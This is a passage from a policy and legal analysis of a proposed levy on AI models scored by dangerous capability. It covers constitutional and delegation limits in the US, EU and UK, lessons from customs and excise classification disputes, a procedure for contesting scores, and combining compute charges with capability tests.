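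A levy of $5 million per point would look more like the insurance payment than the child labour tax, provided that developers who paid it could lawfully release their models. Its weak points are the safety assessor and the detailed testing rules. Charging $400 million for an untested model is harder to defend, because it resembles a punishment for refusing the test. That charge would be easier to defend if refusal stayed legal and developers who were assumed to have the top score could get a refund after a later test showed a lower one. The Court has warned that a tax can become so punitive that it stops being a tax. The $600 million release charge on model C comes closest to that limit, because it would amount to a ban for many companies.

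Even a penalty might survive. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) explains that the distinction between a tax and a penalty matters when Congress uses a tax to enforce rules it could not impose directly. This was true of the insurance payment because, as Cushman notes in *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Transformation of the Taxing Power*, five justices had found the insurance requirement to be outside Congress's power over commerce. By contrast, Congress can almost certainly regulate companies that sell AI across state lines. But a penalty would give developers other protections. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whom the securities regulator accuses of fraud can demand a jury before paying a civil penalty. A developer could claim the same right, and a jury might then have to decide whether a tester had used a good enough scaffold.

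A licence charge would make sense if the government also wanted the power to refuse a release. Calling it that wouldn't settle whether it is legally a tax, since the Supreme Court has upheld payments for liquor and lottery licences as taxes.

### Taxing use instead of ownership

The Congressional Research Service lists several other limits. Tax bills must start in the House of Representatives, Congress can't tax exports, and most federal taxes must apply at the same rate across the country. A "direct" tax must instead raise money from each state in proportion to its population. Recognised direct taxes include taxes on people as such, on land and on personal property.

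A developer could argue that an annual charge for having a dangerous model is a tax on property and therefore a direct tax, which the Constitution requires to be divided among the states by population. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that AI companies pay a tax in shares. They expect a direct-tax challenge to it, though they describe the scope of the rule as far from certain. If the government lost such a case, the levy would be unworkable. For example, if every frontier developer were in California, which has about 12% of the US population, only about $46 million of a $400 million levy could come from there, and the rest would have to come from states with no developers to tax.

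Congress could reduce this risk by taxing an activity, such as releasing a model or using it for real work. That is another reason to charge C's developer once, at release. The developer may do nothing with the model afterwards, and an annual charge would then have no activity to tax.

### How much Congress can leave to an agency

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Congress may let an agency fill in the details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is lenient. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

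In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), a company argued that the Supreme Court should apply a stricter test when Congress delegates the power to tax. The justices unanimously refused. Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to set fees to fund pipeline safety programmes. The statute specified who would pay and how the government could spend the money, and it capped total fees at 105% of the programmes' budget. It let the Secretary base the fees on pipeline length, volume carried over distance, revenue or a combination of these, and the Secretary chose length. An agency can therefore choose between tax bases if Congress has listed them.

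But the statute also barred the Secretary from setting fees case by case, whereas an AI assessor has to make a separate finding about each model. A published formula that converted every model's test results into points in the same way would limit the assessor's discretion.

*Consumers' Research* went further, because the statute contained no rate or cap. Phone companies must contribute to a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. In early 2022 the contribution was 25.2% of the relevant revenue. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. Congress had described what the fund should pay for and told the agency to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. The majority also noted that requiring a number in the statute would endanger many other charges, including banks' deposit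 insurance premiums.

The word "sufficient" would limit an agency less in a corrective tax. An agency can add up the cost of phone subsidies, but the expected harm from a model is speculative, so an agency told to collect "enough to cover the harm" could defend almost any amount. The majority also said that Congress must give more guidance when a decision affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical point.

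The three dissenting justices would generally require Congress to set the tax rate. They noted that the phone contribution rose from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% without any change in the statute. Congress could answer much of that objection by writing $5 million per point into the law, but a fixed rate limits the agency only if the scale is fixed too. If the assessor redefined the scale so that B scored 80 instead of 60, its tax would rise from $200 million to $300 million at the same rate.

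The government also can't use a general power to regulate as authority to tax. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the law does not authorise tariffs. Three of them also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before accepting that Congress gave away a power of great economic importance. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case.

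The ruling interprets one statute and doesn't limit how much taxing power Congress may deliberately delegate. But it probably means that a law telling an agency to "regulate dangerous AI" would not authorise a levy. Chief Justice Roberts contrasted the emergency law with earlier tariff statutes, which name the duties and often cap them. One allows a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days. Others require an investigation and a public hearing first.

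A careful statute might divide the work like this:

| Part of the levy | What Congress would set | What the agency could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | biology, cyber attacks and automated AI research, with a definition of each | which tasks represent each hazard |
| Rate | $5 million per point above 20, with a maximum of $400 million per model | nothing |
| Scale | what a model must be able to do to score 20, 60 or 100 | how to convert test results into points |
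| Testing standard | the best performance a competent tester can bring out within a stated budget | tools, scaffolds and number of attempts |
| Test error | tax the point estimate, and presume the worst where a developer withholds access | how to calculate the error |
| New hazards | whether to add them | which ones to recommend |

The testing standard would have to keep up with technical progress. *Consumers' Research* supports such a standard, because the Court accepted a definition of phone service as an "evolving level" that the agency updates as technology advances. The agency still had to follow the purposes and criteria Congress set. An AI assessor could likewise adopt a better scaffold every few months, but adding a new hazard would expand the tax itself.

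Private laboratories could run the tests. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company prepared the financial projections, and the Court approved because the agency made the final decision, even though the agency rarely changed the company's figures. A certification board could therefore rely on a laboratory's score if the board had real power to reject it. Letting developers set their rivals' scores would be much riskier, since in 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for others.

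The board's independence could cause a separate problem. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that giving such powers to agencies outside the president's control raises substantial constitutional questions. A fixed term for the director would protect scores from political pressure, but it might give a developer grounds to sue.

### Challenging a score in court

Under the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If the law taxed AI models that can break into a "defended" network, a judge would decide independently whether a practice network with no active defenders counted. Judges still usually accept an agency's reasonable technical findings, such as whether ten attempts were enough to test a model.

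In a suit for a tax refund, the court normally decides the facts afresh instead of reviewing the tax agency's reasoning. If Congress simply added the levy to the tax code, a judge might have to choose a hazard score after hearing from two sets of experts. Congress could prevent this by making the board's certificate binding unless the board had acted unreasonably. The tax credit for restoring historic buildings already divides the work this way, with the Interior Department certifying the building and the restoration and the IRS administering the credit.

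A developer could also argue that the law is too vague to give fair notice. Courts are fairly tolerant of vagueness in economic laws without criminal penalties, partly because companies can ask the regulator for guidance. A tax on "catastrophic potential" might still fail, but a tax based on a published list of hazards and a scoring formula probably would not. Keeping individual tasks secret is a harder issue, though examiners routinely keep questions secret while telling candidates what the exam covers. Constitutional due process also requires a fair chance to dispute the bill, so the developer would need some way to show that a task was faulty.

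Retests could increase a model's tax retroactively. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to close an estate-tax loophole with a change that reached back about a year. Raising a model's tax because a tester found a better scaffold three years later would be harder to justify, which is another reason to set a date when tax bills become final.

### Paying before suing

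The Supreme Court (2012) said in the health insurance case that the Anti-Injunction Act, a federal statute, bars suits to stop the collection of a tax, so taxpayers must pay first and then sue for a refund. Congress's choice of label determines whether the Act applies, but not whether the charge is constitutional. In 1922 the Court dismissed one challenge to the child labour charge because Congress had called it a tax, and on the same day held in another case that the charge was a penalty.

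B's developer would therefore have to pay $200 million before a court heard its case, and a small company with a wrong score could fail while it waited. The Tax Court hears some disputes before the tax is paid, mostly over income, estate and gift taxes, but it does not do so for most taxes on products and activities. Congress could let the Tax Court hear disputes over this levy, or let a developer guarantee the disputed part instead of paying it upfront. If B's developer accepted a score of 50 but not 60, it would pay $150 million and guarantee the other $50 million.

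The testing rules might reach court sooner than the tax itself. In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), the Supreme Court let a company challenge a tax reporting requirement without first breaking it and paying the penalty. A developer could try to challenge a legal duty to hand over its model in the same way. If the only consequence of refusing a test were a higher tax, the government could reply that the suit was an attempt to block the tax.

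### Is a model's ability a form of speech?

US courts have given computer code some protection as speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether it also covers a model's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

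A tax based on a cyber score should be fairly safe legally, since the score measures whether a model can break into a network, and governments can regulate what software does. Biology is harder because the hazard is often information in an answer. A tax on models that discuss viruses would look like a tax on discussing a particular subject. A tax based on how much a model helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task would be easier to defend.

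The residual levy is especially open to challenge because publishing B's weights would raise its developer's bill from $65 million to $200 million, which the developer could call a tax on publication. The government would answer that the extra charge is for losing control of a dangerous tool, regardless of the ideas the weights express. The government's argument seems stronger, but no court has decided a case like this.

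### Getting the levy through the Senate

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, a special procedure for laws on spending and revenue. Faivre and Cen consider this a significant advantage of taxation.

The Byrd rule limits what the procedure can be used for. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to another purpose, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. The levy's rate would easily satisfy the rule. But the tax would have no score to use without a duty to give testers an unsafeguarded model, accreditation rules for laboratories and security standards for the test tasks, and those provisions might not satisfy it.

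In 2017, Congress used reconciliation to cut the payment owed by people without health insurance to zero, but left the legal requirement to have insurance in place. In 2021, the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that a minimum wage increase did not qualify for reconciliation, although it would have affected the budget.

The closest precedent for the levy is more encouraging. In 2022, Congress used reconciliation to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, which created a charge on methane from oil and gas facilities, starting at $900 for each tonne above set thresholds. The Environmental Protection Agency already ran a programme under which facilities reported their emissions, and the act required the agency to improve the figures. In 2025, Congress used reconciliation again to postpone the charge until 2034. A simple majority can therefore create such a levy, and a later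 majority can stop it before developers have much reason to change their models.

AI has no comparable reporting programme. Congress could first create one through an ordinary bill, but that would need 60 Senate votes, which reconciliation is meant to avoid. It could instead set the tax at $400 million for every covered model and reduce it for developers that submit results from an accredited test. Each testing rule would then affect revenue, which should help under the Byrd rule, though the parliamentarian might still view the measure as mainly a safety programme.

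### The EU veto and limits on delegation

All 27 member states must generally agree to an EU tax measure. The Commission proposed a tax on digital services in 2018, and a few countries blocked it. The EU could more easily adopt a fee that covers the cost of supervision, as it did for online platforms, but a $200 million charge meant to discourage dangerous capability would far exceed that cost.

The European Commission proposed a carbon tax in 1992, but it never won the unanimous support it needed. In 2003, the EU instead adopted a market in emission permits, which required only a qualified majority. A similar market in permits for hazard points is conceivable, but it would have few traders, and each would depend on a disputed test. Member states could also enact their own levies, though developers might then move.

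If the EU did agree on a levy, its treaties would require the legislation itself to settle the "essential elements", which include the main political choices. The hazards, taxpayers and rates are almost certainly essential elements. The Commission could add the testing method in a delegated act, the form the platform-fee ruling requires.

EU courts also apply a principle of legal certainty, under which rules on charges must be clear and precise enough for payers to know what they owe. A tax on measured capability fits this principle poorly, because a developer learns the amount only after spending its training budget. Publishing the formula and announcing changes well in advance would help. The assessor could also offer a provisional score for an early version of the model, though the score could not be binding if training continued.

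### What UK regulations may decide

The Bill of Rights of 1689 makes it illegal for the government to raise money without Parliament's consent. Courts have applied this to charges that are not called taxes. After the First World War, an official who controlled food supplies gave a dairy company a licence to buy milk on condition that it paid twopence a gallon. In *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies*, the courts held the charge unlawful because Parliament had not clearly authorised it. AISI therefore could not use a general power to supervise AI to charge developers based on their hazard scores.

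Parliament can delegate the power if it does so expressly. UK courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much, but they can cancel regulations that go beyond the Act. They also resist interpreting a statute in a way that lets officials choose how much tax someone owes. In *Vestey v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1979), the House of Lords rejected an interpretation that would have let tax officials decide how much each of several beneficiaries should pay.

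The landfill tax shows how far regulations can go in determining which tax rate applies. Parliament set a standard rate and a much lower one for less polluting waste, and let the Treasury list the materials that qualify for the lower rate. For fine particles left over from waste treatment, regulations add a laboratory test in which a heated sample must lose no more than 10% of its mass for the material to qualify. In 2025–26, the difference between the two rates was £122.10 a tonne.

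A capability levy could use the same structure, with the hazards and rates in an Act and the testing method in regulations. But the landfill test is much simpler, and any competent laboratory should get nearly the same result. If two AI testers produced scores of 55 and 65 under the same regulations, a UK court might well conclude that the official who chose between them had set the tax.

### Where a compute tax is safer

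Congress could write almost all of a compute tax into the statute, charging whoever trains the model $1 per 10^18 FLOP. An agency would still have to decide how to count lower-precision calculations, and whether to include failed runs and the computing used to create training data. Those choices are small compared with designing a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A compute tax would also be less open to challenge as a tax on property, because it would fall on training, which is clearly an activity.

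Judges would find the disputes more familiar, because they often examine business records. The developer would still have to pay before suing, but it could set the money aside before it started training. The Byrd rule would also be less of a threat, because the tax requires record-keeping rather than a national testing programme.

A compute tax would also face some legal objections. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because an exemption left only a few large publishers to pay it. A developer could argue that computing power is like ink, though the comparison would be weaker if the tax also covered other heavy users of computing. In the EU, a compute tax would face the same veto as a capability levy.

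A capability tax targets danger more accurately than a compute tax, but that gives it little legal advantage. The Supreme Court has usually declined to look closely at the regulatory motive or effect of a tax that raises revenue. A compute tax that charged $300 million for harmless model A and $50 million for dangerous model B would be poor policy, but the mismatch alone would probably not make it unlawful.

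## What customs and excise disputes show about contesting a tier

Even under a lawful levy, developers will dispute which tier their models belong in. Customs and tax officials have long handled similar disputes, because the rate on a product often depends on its category. In 1994, for example, the US charged nearly twice as much import duty on a toy figure of a human being as on a toy monster.

### How a classification dispute runs

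The US tariff schedule sorts goods into categories called headings. An importer declares a heading and deposits the duty, and Customs then accepts that heading or chooses another. An importer who disagrees has 180 days to file a protest, which asks Customs to reconsider. Customs can take up to two years to answer. If Customs denies the protest, the importer has another 180 days to sue in the Court of International Trade, but must first pay everything Customs says it owes.

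Judge Wallach explains in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) that a court asks what the tariff heading means, which is a question of law, and whether the product fits that meaning, which is a question of fact. Courts presume that Customs is right about the facts, so the importer has to prove it wrong. Judges decide the meaning of the heading for themselves. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Mead* (2001), they give an ordinary Customs ruling only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

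The court also has to find the right heading, even if neither side proposed it. The federal appeals court for customs cases established this duty in *Jarvis Clark Co. v. United States* (1984). Suppose the assessor gives model B a score of 60 and its developer argues for 50. Under the same rule, a tribunal could decide the evidence supports 56, and the developer would owe $180 million.

The presumption of correctness would be harder to copy. An importer can challenge it by showing the court the product. A developer that can't see the secret test tasks would have little evidence to offer, so it would need another way to check the score.

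### Mutants, cakes and crisps

Toy Biz imported X-Men and other Marvel action figures from China in 1994. Customs classified them as dolls, which carried a 12% duty, but the company argued they were toys representing non-human creatures, which carried a 6.8% duty. The difference was $52,000 on $1 million of figures. In *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003), Judge Barzilay ruled for the company.

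The tariff wording had narrowed from "dolls" to "dolls representing only human beings", so older cases, including one that found G.I. Joe to be a doll, no longer settled the question. Barzilay considered the figures' claws and other non-human features, the characters' fame as mutants, and the packaging. One figure, Longshot, looked like a young man with long blond hair, but the box described extraordinary powers. Barzilay added that a manufacturer couldn't escape the higher duty just by labelling a toy non-human.

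The two sides had already narrowed the dispute. Customs conceded five figures, including Robot Wolverine, and Toy Biz withdrew five others, including Peter Parker. An AI developer and an assessor could likewise agree on most of a model's test results and argue only about the rest.

British tribunals have weighed similarly mixed evidence. The UK charges no value added tax (VAT) on cakes but the standard rate on chocolate-covered biscuits. HMRC's *VFOOD6260*, a manual for tax officials, explains that the authorities had accepted Jaffa Cakes as cakes since VAT began, but reversed their view after a review, and the manufacturer appealed. The tribunal found that the product's size, packaging and place in the shop suggested a biscuit, while its batter and texture suggested a cake. Jaffa Cakes also go hard when stale, as cakes do, whereas biscuits go soft. The tribunal decided that they had enough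 characteristics of cakes to count as cakes.

More money depended on whether Pringles were "similar to potato crisps" and "made from the potato". If they were, Procter & Gamble owed about £100 million for past sales and £20 million a year afterwards. A tribunal ruled against the company in 2007, the High Court reversed that decision, and the Court of Appeal restored it in 2009. The barrister John (2009) explains in *Revenue and Customs Comrs v Procter & Gamble* that the tribunal didn't have to state how much weight it gave each factor or set a minimum potato content. The appeal judges would overturn a specialist tribunal's classification only if no reasonable tribunal could have reached it.

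This deference would suit an AI levy, since a specialist tribunal would understand the tests better than an appeal court. But deciding by overall impression makes the next case hard to predict. An earlier tribunal reached a different result for another product, Pringles Dippers. When $100 million depends on a tier boundary, a developer should be able to work out its tier from a published formula. The tribunal should use its judgement mainly to decide whether a test was valid.

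Expert witnesses would also have a harder job. In another biscuit case, an expert gave the tribunal a table of differences between cakes and biscuits, and anyone could compare the table with the product. AI experts would often run their own tests and get different scores. A tribunal should give little weight to a score from the developer's expert unless the expert's tools were at least as good as the assessor's and the computing budget at least as large.

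### Ford's removable seats

Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with a second row of seats, declared them as passenger vehicles and paid 2.5% duty instead of the 25% charged on cargo vans. On a van worth $20,000, the difference would be $4,500. Before the vans left the port, Ford's contractor removed the second row, which took less than a minute per van, and covered the floor behind the front seats, so customers received two-seat cargo vans.

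Designing a product to qualify for a lower duty is called tariff engineering, and it is generally legal. Customs has long classified goods by their condition on arrival. The trade court accepted Ford's argument in 2017 because the vans had arrived with working seats, but the appeals court reversed the decision in 2019. The passenger heading covers vehicles "principally designed" to carry people, so Judge Wallach also considered why Ford had designed the vans as it had. The seats had cheaper fabric and no headrests, Ford's brochures advertised cargo space, and before building the vans, Ford had hired a contractor to discard every seat.

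The customs law blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) points out that the decision left tariff engineering lawful. The court did not decide whether the seats were a "disguise or artifice", because it could classify the vans without doing so.

The AI equivalent would be to submit a model with its biology module switched off and restore the module after the test. A developer that trains and sells a model without the dangerous skill should keep the lower tax, because the tax is meant to reduce that skill. An assessor could distinguish the two cases by checking whether customers receive the tested version and how easily someone could restore the skill. Design documents and contracts would help, as they did in Ford's case.

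However, the tax should not depend on proof of the developer's intent. The law could define the taxed product as the most capable version that anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses during the tax period. That definition would cover both a planned alteration and an innocent upgrade, so the tribunal would need evidence of intent only when considering a penalty.

In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million without admitting liability. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M* says the settlement also covered claims that Ford had understated the value of some vehicles. According to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024), about $183 million of the settlement was lost duty and $181 million was penalties, so the penalty was about 0.99 times the duty. By the earlier deterrence formula, a penalty of that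 size makes honesty cheaper than evasion only if the chance of detection exceeds about 50%.

### Japan's low-malt beers

Japan taxed beer by its malt content, which encouraged brewers to invent drinks that fell just outside the definition of beer. *Bad tax, bad beer* (2002), a column from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, lists a tax of about 78 yen on a 350-millilitre can with at least 67% malt. In 1994 Suntory introduced a drink with 65% malt, which was taxed at about 53 yen a can, and Sapporo followed with one below 25%. These low-malt beers became known as happoshu.

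In 1996 the government extended the full beer rate to drinks with at least 50% malt. It also raised the lowest rate, but the tax on a can with less than 25% malt was still only about 37 yen, and more brewers moved into that category. By 2002 happoshu had almost 40% of the combined market. *Japanese Drinkers Stick Near to Beer* reports that after another tax increase in 2003, Sapporo made a drink with no malt, starting a category known as "third beer", which eventually outsold happoshu.

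The government finally removed the differences between the rates. After gradual changes from 2020, it has taxed all three categories at about 54 yen a can since October 1, 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Beer makers prep for battle as Japan unifies liquor taxes* (2026) reports that the four big brewers planned to turn leading third-beer brands into beers. In October, their beer sales rose 22% from a year earlier, happoshu sales fell 36% and third-beer sales fell 85%, according to *Tax Cut Boosts Beer Sales in Japan by 20 Pct in Oct* (2026). Some of this change must be relabelling, since when a brand becomes a beer, its sales move to the beer category.

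Japan spent more than thirty years changing the definitions, which kept leading to new drinks. A capability levy can't copy Japan's solution completely, because it is supposed to charge more for more dangerous models. But it can avoid large jumps in tax. Under the continuous schedule, moving from a score of 59 to 61 raises the tax by $10 million, so developers have less reason to redesign a model or go to court over the difference.

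A Japanese dispute also shows that a borderline product can be expensive for its maker. Sapporo began selling Goku Zero as a third beer in June 2013. In 2014 the tax authorities questioned its category, and Sapporo withdrew it, paid ¥11.5 billion in extra tax and relaunched it as happoshu. The Japan Times (2014) put the company's projected profit for that year at only ¥5 billion.

Sapporo then decided that the original category had been correct and asked for its money back. The authorities refused in April 2015 and, as The Japan Times (2015) reported, did not reveal why. Sapporo would not publicly explain its secret brewing process. The company sued in 2017 and lost in the district court in 2019 and on appeal in 2020. An AI dispute would also involve secrets on both sides, so the tribunal would need closed hearings and access to all the evidence.

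### Where the comparison fails

Barzilay quotes an older customs case that called samples "potent witnesses". A judge can look at the claws on a Wolverine figure, and both sides can measure the malt in a beer, but nobody can find a model's hazard score by looking at its weights.

A van imported in 2011 is also still the same van when a court considers it in 2019, but a hosted model can change several times before its first hearing. The developer should have to deposit a frozen copy of the tested version, including its tools and settings. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, would let both sides check that nobody had altered them. For a hosted model, the copy could stay in a secure government facility.

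A laboratory can repeat a malt test indefinitely, but a secret AI task loses value once a developer has seen it. A second test with different secret tasks would avoid this problem and give the developer the independent check that the presumption of correctness requires.

### A workable procedure

Customs authorities can prevent some disputes by issuing advance rulings, in which they tell an importer how they will classify a product before it arrives. US Customs usually answers simple requests within about 30 days, and the EU's rulings normally last three years. Ford's settlement requires it to request such rulings for certain new vehicles that it starts importing over the following five years.

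An advance ruling could settle whether an update counts as a new version, or whether the assessor will test a planning model and a biology model together, but it can't determine the score of an unfinished model. The ruling should bind the assessor only if the developer described the product accurately.

The assessor should also publish a testing protocol for each tax year, covering the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the scoring formula. A better scaffold invented in June should normally enter the protocol the following January. Otherwise an unchanged model could move to a different tier, as Jaffa Cakes briefly did.

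After the score, the procedure could follow this timetable:

| Step | Deadline after the score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 14 days | The developer points out factual errors |
| Protest | 30 days | The developer states which results it disputes and pays the undisputed tax |
| Neutral retest | 75 days | A second laboratory, chosen by lottery, tests the frozen copy with different secret tasks |
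| Tribunal | 165 days | A judge and two technical experts decide the score |

The retest would follow the same protocol, and the final score would be the average of the two results unless the tribunal found a fault in one of them. Suppose a model with a true score of 55 measures 61, just above the notch at 60. The average falls below 60 if the retest gives less than 59. With an error of 5 points, the retest would remove the mistaken charge 79% of the time. If the true score were 65 and the first measurement were still 61, the retest would wrongly remove the charge 12% of the time.

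Letting only developers request retests would bias the results downward. A developer whose model measures 61 has a 34% chance of getting below the boundary on a retest, even if 61 is exactly right. That chance is worth an expected $34 million, far more than the assumed $2.75 million cost of a test. A developer whose model measures 59 would never ask for one. The law should require a retest for every score near a boundary, on either side. On the continuous schedule, the average could raise the bill as easily as lower it, so a developer would pay for a retest only if it believed the first score was more than about 1.1 points too high.

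If the parties still disagreed, the technical tribunal would hear the case. Its members would need security clearance and could have no recent ties to the assessor or any developer. They could inspect disputed tasks in private, order another test and choose a score that neither side had proposed. The developer should have to prove errors in its own records, while the assessor should have to show that the secret tasks worked properly. An appeal to an ordinary court would cover only questions of law.

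If the developer paid the disputed tax and won, the government should refund the money with interest at a market rate. If the developer gave a guarantee instead of paying and lost, it should owe interest at the same rate. On a disputed $50 million at 5% a year, interest would come to about $1.1 million over 165 days and about $26 million over eight and a half years, the length of Ford's classification dispute.

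### Disputes that outlast the product

The commercial lives of AI models vary. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers less than five months after its release in February 2025, while Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus available for about 22 months. The table assumes a fairly generous life of 18 months. The table also includes a recent UK case, *Ferrero UK Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), in which the First-tier Tribunal decided that the filling in Nutella biscuits did not make them subject to standard-rate VAT.

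| Dispute | Period counted | Length | Number of model lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Men figures | 1994 imports to January 2003 judgment | more than 8 years | more than 5 |
| Ford vans | December 2011 import to June 2020, when the Supreme Court declined the case | 8.5 years | 5.7 |
| Goku Zero | April 2015 refusal to December 2020 Supreme Court decision | 5.7 years | 3.8 |
| Nutella biscuits | 2023 appeal to August 2025 decision | about 2 years | about 1.3 |
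| Proposed AI procedure | score to tribunal decision | 165 days | 0.3 |

A dispute that reaches a judgment might therefore last between one and six model lifetimes. Marks & Spencer's litigation over chocolate teacakes took even longer, more than ten years, according to the law firm CMS. But these are well-known cases, and many disputes end with a protest or a settlement, so the average classification dispute is probably much shorter.

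A company that wins a late judgment can still recover money, as Toy Biz did, but the ruling may have no effect on later products. By the time Barzilay ruled, the United States had abolished import duty on all toys. A late judgment on an AI model would do little to help its developer decide what to train next.

Even 165 days is longer than the gap between some releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. The tribunal should therefore finish the case on the frozen copy while the assessor tests the new version separately. The tribunal's rulings on general questions, such as which tools the protocol allows, could apply to both versions. The trade court did something similar for Toy Biz, putting four related cases on hold while it decided one test case.

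## Combining a compute charge with capability tests

A government could use training compute to choose which models to test, and collect a compute charge while it waits for the results. Testing fewer models would leave developers with fewer scores to dispute. The EU's AI Act already combines compute and capability measures in a similar way, but to impose duties on developers rather than a tax.

### The EU's presumption

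The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the law as amended to July 27, 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

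Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold. The developer may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, which can submit benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them.

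The guidelines also settle several points that a tax law would have to address. The duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments, and if the developer wins, they end only on the day it learns of the decision. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change or the developer misled it. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class, so it would treat B and C alike, as a levy on raw capability does.

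All three invented models exceed the compute threshold. A's developer could argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A's compute is 30 times the threshold, while B's and C's are each five times.

The Act lists criteria that the Commission can use to designate models below the line, including the number of parameters, the amount of training data, benchmark results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

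The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. No successful rebuttal or designation appears to be public yet, so it is unclear how much evidence either would require.

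The compute threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act has no automatic formula for updating the threshold and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. At that level, only model A, which is harmless, would still fall under the presumption, and the Commission would have to find B and C by other means.

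### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics to advise the state on AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, advises against using training compute alone. It concludes that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as a cheap first filter to find developers that deserve closer scrutiny.

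Bommasani and colleagues compare possible thresholds by when the measurement is available, how hard it is to make and whether outsiders can check it. Compute is available early and easy to measure. Capability tests are closer to the purpose of a policy against misuse, but experts haven't agreed on which ones to trust. They also recommend that governments be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold's value.

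A compute filter can miss dangerous models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) also calls compute thresholds a useful first screen, but points out that they ignore the computing a model uses after training. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The compute charge would then fall from $100 million to $1 million, and the model would be below the EU's threshold.

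The filter also depends on developers reporting their compute honestly. Ansari's earlier paper finds that existing rules rely on these reports, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' records could provide a check, except when developers train models on their own computers.

Suppose developers release 100 models a year, 20 of them above the compute line, and a full hazard test costs $2.75 million. Testing all 100 would cost $275 million, while testing only the 20 would cost $55 million. Testing a random tenth of the other 80 as well would add eight tests and $22 million. If a dangerous model below the line would owe $200 million, a random test would raise more in expected tax than it costs when the chance of finding one exceeds about 1.4%. Tax collected is only a rough guide to harm prevented, but with a threshold this low, the assessor probably should not ignore small models.

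### Four ways to charge

The simplest design is a compute charge with no tests. Sammet and Wale proposed a related tax on training data and parameter count, with rates the government would keep adjusting. They preferred a linear fee, partly because nobody knows how large a dangerous model has to be. If a dangerous model needed half as many parameters as expected, a linear fee on it would fall by half, while a steeply curved one might almost disappear. A compute charge should probably be linear for the same reason.

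The second design is the capability levy alone, which requires a test of every model. The third uses the compute charge as a deposit and settles the difference after the test:

balance due = capability levy − compute deposit

A's developer would pay $300 million at first and get it all back. The developers of B and C would each pay a $50 million deposit and another $150 million after the test.

The fourth design keeps a compute charge permanently and adds a surcharge for models in high capability tiers. It could raise the same total from the three models by halving the compute rate to $0.50 per 10^18 FLOP and setting the surcharge at $100 million for a hazard score of 50 or more.

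| Design | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute charge only | $300m | $50m | $50m | $400m |
| Capability charge only | $0 | $200m | $200m | $400m |
| Deposit, with refunds only for developers that ask for a test | $0 | $50m | $50m | $100m |
| Deposit, adjusted up or down after a compulsory test | $0 | $200m | $200m | $400m |
| Half-rate compute charge plus surcharge | $150m | $125m | $125m | $400m |

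### Why voluntary refunds fail

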